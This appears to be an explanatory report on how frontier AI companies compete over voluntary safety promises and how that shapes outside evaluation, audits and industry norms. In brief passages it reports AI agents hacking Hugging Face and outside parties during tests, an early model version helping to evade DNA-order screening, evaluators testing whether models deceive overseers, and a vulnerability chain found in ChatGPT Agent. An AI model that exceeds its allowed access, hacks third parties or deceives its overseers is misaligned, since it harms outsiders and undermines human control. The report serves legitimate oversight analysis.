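# How AI companies compete over public safety promises, and what this does to external oversight

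## What do AI companies promise about safety, and who checks?

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models. All of them have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, hold back a model that looks too dangerous and let outsiders examine their work. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, meaning that no law requires a company to make or keep them. Companies also respond to each other's promises. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators roughly the access its own staff have, and OpenAI made the same pledge within a day. This rivalry might make outside scrutiny deeper and more independent, but it might also let companies choose the terms on which others examine them.

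Five developers matter most to this report. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models it runs on. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has let anyone download some of its strongest models. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX, so it sometimes signs documents as SpaceXAI.

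### Four kinds of promise

The most familiar promise is to test models before releasing them. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the hacking abilities of its upcoming model, Astra, before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

When a company promises to publish, the result is usually a system card, a report it issues alongside a model. OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026, the same day as the model. It has chapters on training data, OpenAI's internal use of the model, safeguards, and the model's abilities in biology, hacking and improving AI systems. But system cards often give little information about how a company reached its results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*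 (September 2026).

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out what they will test, how they will respond to the results, and their promise to hold back a dangerous model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "critical" cyber capabilities if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules and told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release*. This was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided what followed. Anthropic had made a stronger promise, to pause training if its models' abilities outstripped its ability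 to control them. It scaled that promise back in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone could leave the world less safe if less careful rivals carried on.

The last promise is to give outsiders access. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. NPR described the partnership as the first of its type in the field. Access makes the other promises easier to check. Without it, outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that it ran the tests properly, reported them in full and applied its own threshold.

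### The first joint set: July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises:

1. Red-team models, which means attacking them on purpose to find faults, using both staff and outsiders. The areas include biological and chemical weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias.
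2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on each significant new model's abilities, limits and safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
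8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already on the market, which at the time meant GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. Read literally, this allowed a company one step behind the leaders to keep releasing models without red-teaming them or reporting on them. A second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of September 2023, instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

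Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies had not said how red-team results would affect a decision to release a model. The companies also had not said whether outside experts would test the final model or an earlier version that might still change. Some of the promises called for third-party oversight, but the companies gave no details of who would audit them or hold them to account, as Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day they were announced. Anyone who later wanted to check whether the companies had complied had to rely largely on what those companies chose to publish.

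The administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. Three years later the Trump administration also chose a voluntary agreement. In the White House accord of late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". No law requires frontier developers to use one, NPR reported, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it.

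### Who checks

Governments have set up institutes to check AI companies' safety promises. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under that name, NIST announced. It was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), around the time an executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

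The US center for AI safety is in a weak position. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. The administration finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

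CAISI's British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which says it works with developers to inform governments about AI's risks and to help the companies strengthen their security. Like CAISI, it works with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement.

Non-profit evaluators do much of the remaining specialist testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what models can do on their own and has reviewed companies' risk reports. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone misuse biology. Transluce develops methods for examining how models behave. Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them, is usually mentioned alongside these groups. One estimate quoted by NPR puts the field at only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

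Commercial firms, most prominently Accenture, have also begun checking AI models. Accenture has a separate business arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses. Scale AI works with the government, and built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, and ran about 30 frontier models through it.

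The last group of assessors works without inside access to the companies. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, grades companies in its AI Safety Index, largely on public evidence. These graders don't need a company's permission, and no company can punish them by withdrawing access. But their evidence is limited. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, which rarely show whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

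### Testing a model and auditing a company

These overseers do different jobs. Some test models, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The team had access from 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. It tried several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards. In one test, it asked the model to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate filtering software switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time. This account comes from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which SecureBio published itself.

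The finding was useful, but it covered only particular versions of one model during three weeks in autumn. It could not show how OpenAI operates as a company, including who has the authority to switch the filters off, how well it protects its model weights, or what happens when a safety team objects to a launch date.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or the organisation that runs it, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. They define a frontier AI audit as a combination of the two, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor would therefore look at models the company uses only internally, its security, and how it makes safety decisions.

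By their account, nobody was yet doing this in full at the end of 2025. They propose four levels of assurance and say the top two are not yet feasible. The lowest level matches the best current practice, such as METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company itself.

An audit with a badly chosen scope can still fail to serve its purpose. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

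### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

"Independent evaluation" can describe a government team with months of access or a small non-profit with four days. Asking the same six questions about each arrangement makes them comparable. Most of the questions follow from the conditions in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. More than 100 researchers and practitioners endorsed these conditions, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

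1. Who chooses the evaluator? Usually the company does. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, describes outside assessment as something its members carry out "where appropriate", which leaves them to judge when that is. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor.
2. Who pays? The letter's signatories rule out any payment that depends on the findings. Subtler dependence is harder to remove. METR accepts free use of companies' products, though it says it takes no other payment from them, and it has disclosed that this and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms.
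3. What may the evaluator see? Most get only what an ordinary user gets. The signatories want embedded evaluators to have the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.
4. Whom may it talk to? The signatories ask for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff and an unfiltered line to the company's board.
5. What may it publish? Some redaction, the removal of confidential material before publication, is reasonable. The signatories would put a time limit on it and confine it to matters such as trade secrets, privacy and security. SecureBio shows companies its reports in advance but gives them no authority to remove unfavourable findings.
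6. What protects the evaluator and its informants from retaliation? The signatories want safeguards against lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report. Those protections are for evaluators, and an employee who tells one something damaging needs protection as well. Retaliation can also be quiet. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, cannot stop the hope of future access from shaping a current evaluation.

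The questions separate an evaluator's quality from its independence, which are easily confused. Quality is whether the evaluator could find a real problem, and it depends mainly on what the evaluator may see, whom it may talk to and how long it has. Whether the public would hear of that problem is a matter of independence, which depends more on who chooses and funds the evaluator, whether it has the right to publish and whether it is protected from retaliation.

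An outside review can be thorough even when the public has to rely on the company's own account of it. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Its US counterpart, CAISI, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. These details come from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and both UK AISI and CAISI's parent agency, NIST, referred readers to the companies' own blog posts for the account. Nothing suggests that OpenAI left anything out, but a reader of its post would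 have had no way to tell.

SecureBio had too little time for its earlier assessment of Astra. OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing and SecureBio got four, although AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit. The public knows this because SecureBio was free to disclose it, NPR reported, but it could not report what longer testing might have found.

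## Why would rival companies compete over safety promises?

A company that lets outsiders examine its models risks an unflattering report like SecureBio's on Astra. Anthropic has argued for years that a company should take that risk, and that its rivals will then do the same.

### The race to the top

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems, perhaps with catastrophic results. It still planned to build frontier models because it thought many of the worst safety problems might appear only in them. It also planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate those models.

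Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this strategy a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the aim is to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". The argument is that if one company adopts a safety practice and keeps making money, its rivals can no longer say that the practice is unaffordable. Customers, recruits and governments would start to prefer companies that have it, and the rivals would adopt it to avoid losing them, raising the standard without a law.

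In an October 2026 reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". This is plausible, since rivals don't have to match a company that isn't taking their customers. But it is also convenient for AI companies, because it lets them present almost any investment in faster AI as an investment in safety.

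In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei welcomed that Anthropic's peers had come to agree with positions it had held for years. But he also described evidence of AI's power and risks that had recently become undeniable. Rivals may have changed their minds because of that evidence rather than Anthropic's example.

### Who rewards a safety promise?

The race to the top depends on somebody rewarding companies for safety, and customers sometimes do. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In the following days Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. So consumers can notice a stand and like it, but a public fight with the government is much easier to notice than a promise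 about testing. Anthropic also scaled back its promise to pause training in the same month, so the new users were not obviously rewarding its safety commitments as a whole.

Business customers may be less impressed by safety promises. Anthropic told prospective investors that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Some safeguards also make the product worse. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and Amodei says competitors advertise their own looser rules. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* makes a better commercial case for safety, arguing that failures by AI agents could damage business customers' trust. That risk gives a company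 a reason to avoid accidents, but much less reason to admit evaluators who might find failures.

Staff seem to have more influence. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts drew responses from AI researchers and from lawmakers of both parties, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Amodei published his pledge on outside evaluators four days after the posts, and OpenAI followed. The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation mattered, though the reasons Amodei gave were AI's growing role in building its own successors and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

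The evidence about recruits is only indirect. When employees of frontier companies signed an open letter in July 2026 about slowing AI development, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Mowshowitz quotes these figures, which are based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic's reputation may attract people who worry about AI, but its staff may also have found it easier to sign because their chief executive had.

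Anthropic evidently thinks that safety matters to investors, or at least that it should warn them. On 26 October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) opens with the company's status as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, and presents that status as consistent with its commitment to safety. But the company also says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve this purpose, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Ordinary shareholders will have little say in the matter, because the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most questions and a trust with no financial stake will generally choose most of the board.

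Those shareholders can still buy or sell, so they could reward safety through the share price. In June 2026, the industry was still waiting for Anthropic's offering to show whether safety measures raise or lower a company's value, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed its offering until 2027 and cited safety concerns. The delay looks costly, but a company can have several reasons for delaying an offering.

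Governments can reward a safety promise by turning it into law. Anthropic backed laws in California, New York and Illinois intended to make developers more open about their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. A company that already publishes this information has little to change, while a more secretive rival has more. But governments can also punish a company for setting limits. After Anthropic refused in February to drop limits on how the military could use Claude, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated it a national security risk. The dispute wasn't about testing, but the punishment probably discouraged other companies from setting limits of their own.

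Courts don't reward companies for safety promises, but investors can sue over misleading statements in a securities filing. The State of AI described the dilemma this created for Anthropic. Describing the dangers as its own staff do would give plaintiffs' lawyers and short sellers a document to use against the company, but if it played them down, its own researchers might contradict it in public. Anthropic filed more than 90 pages of risk factors, including a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. This legal pressure favours broad warnings and vague promises, because both are hard to use in a lawsuit.

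Courts have also had to decide whether the government may punish a company for its position. A federal district court ruled in August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. A divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation a month later, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

### When silence looks bad

There is an economic argument that companies will reveal even mediocre results voluntarily. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose that companies' safety scores lie evenly between 0 and 100, that every company can prove its own score for free, and that customers know this. It works in steps:

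1. If every company stayed silent, customers would assume that each one was average and give it 50.
2. A company that scores 80 loses by this, so it publishes its score. So does every other company above 50.
3. Customers now know that the silent companies score below 50, and they assume an average of 25. Every company above 25 publishes.
4. The assumed score of a silent company falls to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on. In the end only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

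Economists use the term "unravelling" for what happens when some companies disclose information and the rest follow because silence would look suspicious. This can happen even if no company has good motives. It would explain why an AI company responds quickly to a rival's pledge. Once Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators, people would have had reason to ask what OpenAI was hiding if it said nothing.

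The argument holds only if people can check the claims. If nobody can, a company that scores 20 can announce 90 as easily as a company that scores 90. Customers who understand this ignore both announcements and go back to assuming every company scores 50. The safer company then gains nothing by telling the truth and has less reason to spend money on safety.

Unravelling also fails if customers don't notice silence. Suppose again that companies can prove their scores, but customers still assume a silent company scores 50. A company that scores 80 will publish, but one that scores 30 does better by keeping quiet, so the process stops after the first round. Similarly, where nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthier foods tend to use them and makers of less healthy ones often don't, according to *When Life Gives You AI* (2026). AI companies can be silent in a subtler way, by publishing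 a long system card that leaves out an unflattering test. Only a reader who knew the test belonged there would notice the omission.

Companies can also have innocent reasons for silence. A company may keep quiet about how it protects its model weights because the details would help a thief. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that a company may also be keeping its 2023 commitments without publishing proof. Some firms that sell AI to American public bodies worry that public-records requests will expose whatever they disclose. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reports that many of them, including some that support disclosure in principle, give general, business-oriented answers on the buyers' disclosure forms.

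*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matched 1,901 AI incidents with companies' securities filings, found little sign of unravelling, in which one company's openness draws out the rest. Filings should be a good place to find it, since false statements there carry legal penalties and investors are paid to read them. In 1,049 cases the company had not previously disclosed that type of risk, and in only 9% of those did it do so afterwards. Companies themselves reported 1.7% of all the incidents. They began disclosing new types of risk together, after ChatGPT came out, rather than following whichever company disclosed a risk first. Most of these companies do not build frontier models, so the finding may not carry over fully, but it counts against the idea that unravelling happens reliably.

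An outside evaluator with enough access and the freedom to publish can repair part of this.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a company gains 5 points in sales, recruits and goodwill if the public believes it is open. Giving evaluators real access uses up 3 of those points, while making an empty announcement uses up none. But if somebody exposes the announcement as empty, which happens with probability p, the company gains nothing and loses 2 points.

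- Real access pays 5 − 3 = 2.
- The empty announcement pays 5 × (1 − p) − 2 × p = 5 − 7p.
- Silence pays 0.

Real access is the better choice only if 2 is greater than 5 − 7p, so p, the chance of exposure, must be above 3/7, or about 43%. If that chance is 20%, the empty announcement has an expected value of 3.6 and is better than real access. At 60%, its expected value falls to 0.8, which makes real access the better choice.

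The threshold is the cost of access divided by the sum of the gain and the extra loss. If exposure cost the company 10 on top of the forfeited gain, the threshold would fall to 3/15, or 20%. A lower cost of access would also reduce it. A company that has ruled out real access chooses between an empty announcement and silence. It does better with the announcement as long as p is below 5/7, about 71%, which gives it an incentive to match its rivals' promises.

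The example leaves out partial access, which is less burdensome for a company than full access and harder to expose than entirely fake access. It also treats p, the chance of exposure, as fixed, but a company that chooses its evaluators, limits what they see and approves what they publish has considerable control over that chance. Rivals can therefore compete hard over announcements while giving evaluators only limited access.

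### Promises that cost the lead

Publishing a report or letting evaluators in costs a company money and causes some embarrassment, but it leaves the company in roughly the same position relative to its rivals. Slowing down would make it lose ground to them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory.

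Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each have to decide whether to slow down or race, and both would rather slow down together than race together. Anthropic does better by racing whatever OpenAI does, because racing keeps it from falling behind if OpenAI races and gives it the lead if OpenAI slows down. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI. So both companies race, and both get a result they like less than slowing down together.

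A company can't get its rivals to slow down just by setting a good example. By Amodei's own account, the race to the top works best when the careful company is at the frontier, and a company that slows down alone falls behind. Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with this. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company will admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but wants the rest of the industry to join in before it slows development.

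Companies sometimes give up part of a lead. Amodei says that Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. He estimates that the delay probably sacrificed a significant part of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's safety measures have required sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced it to act in several cases. Delaying a release is also a smaller sacrifice than slowing development, because the company can keep using and improving the model internally.

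By the day after the July 2026 letter was published, 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed it. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", meaning AI's acceleration of its own development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so some of the people who set the pace of development were saying that no company could safely slow down alone.

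The letter is good evidence of what its signers believe, with some reservations. They were a self-selected group of about 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so signing it was hardly rebellious. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Coxon signed under his own name and was no longer in his job six weeks later. It is also convenient for a company's leaders to believe that they cannot slow down until everyone else does.

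One response to the dilemma is a conditional commitment. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks companies' safety promises, describes it as a promise to act if the company gets assurance that all other frontier developers will too, along with an explanation of how it could get that assurance. A company that makes this promise can't be left slowing down alone. If Anthropic and OpenAI both make it, and each can check on the other, neither can race while the other holds back, because the first to race releases the other from its promise. That leaves slowing together or racing together, and both companies prefer to slow together.

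A promise that applies only if all rivals agree is also very easy to make, because the company doesn't have to do anything until they do, and the least willing rival can block it. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from the prominent signers of the July letter, and American companies also worry about Chinese ones. How a company would get assurance about its rivals is therefore the part of the promise worth reading closely. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any agreement on pace. If he is right, a fairly undemanding promise to give evaluators access could make a much more demanding promise about pace possible.

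A company that fears catastrophe may prefer a joint slowdown to winning the race. If so, it mainly needs proof that its rivals have slowed down too. A company that would still rather win will cheat if it can, so proof must be backed by a penalty. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argues that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

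### The safetywashing objection

Safetywashing means presenting a company as safer than its conduct warrants. A blunt form of the accusation is that companies don't believe their own warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win regulations that would suit the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that after many years of judging corporate spin he thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon the following year supports his view, since it put a good deal of the company's business at risk.

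The objection still applies if a company is sincere, and sincerity may strengthen it. The commentator Liron Shapira grants that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but he complains that a worried company that keeps building AI makes it acceptable for anybody to build AI. Its promises reassure staff who might otherwise leave and lawmakers who might otherwise act, and sincere people are more reassuring than cynics. Competition then favors promises that companies can keep without falling behind, and companies rewrite the ones that would really slow them down. If rivals match every pledge, the public sees several companies under outside scrutiny and may conclude that somebody is handling the problem.

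Nathan Calvin, the critic to whom Amodei was replying in October 2026, could point to many of Anthropic's actions to support this case. Over the previous year Anthropic had made deals for $500 billion of computing power and spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. It had abandoned its promise to slow or stop unilaterally, and had adopted a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on models used only inside the company. When Claude hacked outsiders during tests, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration.

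The usual reply is that even an insincere promise gives people something to hold a company to. Calvin's list had force because Anthropic had said publicly what kind of company it meant to be. A company that had never promised anything could have ignored him, but Amodei answered at length and admitted that some of the items were mistakes. Anthropic had already walked back the letter to Congress.

Public criticism does not always make a company keep its promises. Amodei defended the abandoned promise and the weaker framework by saying Anthropic needed flexibility, and Calvin could not force the company to reverse either change. Criticism works mainly on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and only when a promise is specific enough to break. Unlike a pledge to use outside assessment "where appropriate", a pledge to give named evaluators the same access as employees is specific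 enough, because anyone can ask the evaluators what they saw.

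## How does one company's public promise become a norm for the others?

OpenAI took only a day to match Anthropic's September 2026 pledge on outside evaluators. Safety frameworks took about a year and a half to spread across the industry, so it is easier to see how it happened. A promise usually becomes a norm in five steps:

1. One company commits itself in public to a practice.
2. Rivals adopt their own versions.
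3. Employees and critics call out the companies that have not.
4. Companies put the practice into a joint declaration, or governments put it into law.
5. Companies revise their versions, which changes what everybody expects.

The steps overlap. Anthropic began to loosen its framework while some of its rivals were still writing their first.

### The first safety framework

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023, but the idea came from outside the company. Anthropic credited it at the time to METR, then called ARC Evals, which had been developing what it called responsible scaling policies. The British government was also urging companies to adopt something similar. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed this and said it wanted every frontier developer to have such a policy.

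The policy consists of if-then promises. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Before training one, Anthropic would have to protect the model's weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. It could deploy the model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get its help in causing a catastrophe.

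Anthropic (2023) also said it would test for the next level each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. It would design the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin below the level that worried it. Because the margin was larger than the gap between tests, a model should not have been able to go from safe to dangerous during training without a test in between. If a test triggered and the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

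The part that changed most in later years concerned rivals. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not relax its rules just because other companies' models were already dangerous, since it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom." It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

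Anthropic hoped other companies would adopt similar policies. Under such a policy, a company can't train its next model until it has solved the safety problems of that model's level. Anthropic reasoned that if every frontier developer adopted one, their desire to build the next model would give them a reason to work on safety. An Anthropic employee introducing *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* wrote that companies and countries should "build off each others' ideas".

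### What rivals copied

OpenAI announced in an update for the same British summit that it was developing its own framework, and published a test version that December. OpenAI would score each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, both before and after adding safeguards. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it couldn't bring the risk below critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). OpenAI acknowledged the organisations that had already published responsible scaling policies, and encouraged the rest of the industry to do the same.

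A company can copy the structure of another company's framework without copying its strictness. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from that week, welcomed OpenAI's document as a responsible scaling policy under another name. An update to the post a day later warned that OpenAI had set its thresholds so high that a model might be able to kill everyone without scoring critical in any category.

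Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, calling it "exploratory" and aiming to implement it fully by early 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2024). In the forum post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a critic complained that the framework contained no commitments and was vague about safeguards. The critic hoped that Google had merely hurried to publish something before the following week's AI summit in Seoul.

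At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By March 2025, METR (2025) listed twelve, including documents from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia and a draft from xAI. Two rivals had followed Anthropic in the eight months before the summit, and nine more companies published frameworks in the ten months after it. The joint commitments seem to have spread the practice faster than Anthropic's example did. But governments could hardly have asked sixteen companies for frameworks if nobody had written one, and the three existing frameworks showed that it was feasible.

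The companies that published later had a wide choice of examples to follow. Meta's framework, published in February 2025, covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons but left out the danger that a model might escape human control, which had been central to Anthropic's framework. Meta did promise to stop developing any model whose risk it judged critical and could not reduce. xAI published a draft the same month that applied only to unspecified future models. It said it would finish the document within three months but didn't publish a final version until August.

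Nearly all of these companies kept the basic structure of listing dangerous abilities, testing for them and matching safeguards to them. METR found that the companies behind the first three frameworks also all intended to explore some kind of accountability, such as oversight by boards or third parties, and reserved the right to change the rules. The companies differed much more over when they would stop. OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise to halt development but chose its own threshold, while Google DeepMind said in early 2025 only that it might put a model on hold.

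Governments then made frameworks compulsory in some places. Anthropic (2026) says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and that voluntary policies like its own informed these rules. A company under such rules can't simply stop publishing a framework, but it can still weaken the parts that go beyond what the law requires, and it can keep its voluntary commitments in a separate document. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI likewise wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian and European laws, alongside its Preparedness Framework.

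### Calling out the laggards

People can only criticise a company for leaving something out if they already expect it. By spring 2025 they expected a system card with every major model. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had promised to report on significant new models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, said the company would continue to publish its findings with each frontier release, and listed six earlier examples. The day before, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, so the company was itself deciding which models its promise covered.

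Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It called the release experimental and said it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Critics pointed out that the public could already use it. Google published the card on 16 April, while the model was still in preview. This was earlier than planned, which suggests that the criticism had some effect. The card was light on details, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, and a much longer technical report followed in June. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of having broken the commitments it had signed in Seoul. Before Seoul, they could have criticised the delay as bad practice, but not as a breach of a signed commitment.

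xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card at all. Within days, employees of two rivals objected on X. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless and a break with what the other big developers did. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's approach irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was advising xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but xAI had not published the results. It issued a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

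Rivals' employees have an interest in making a competitor look careless. They are also some of the few people who know what testing a frontier model involves, and their criticism opens their own employers to similar criticism. Marks admitted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems of their own. Noam Brown of OpenAI has publicly criticised the tests that Anthropic used to rule out dangerous abilities in AI research.

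In both disputes the critics got a document, but they had less influence over its contents and no influence over the weeks when people used the model without one.

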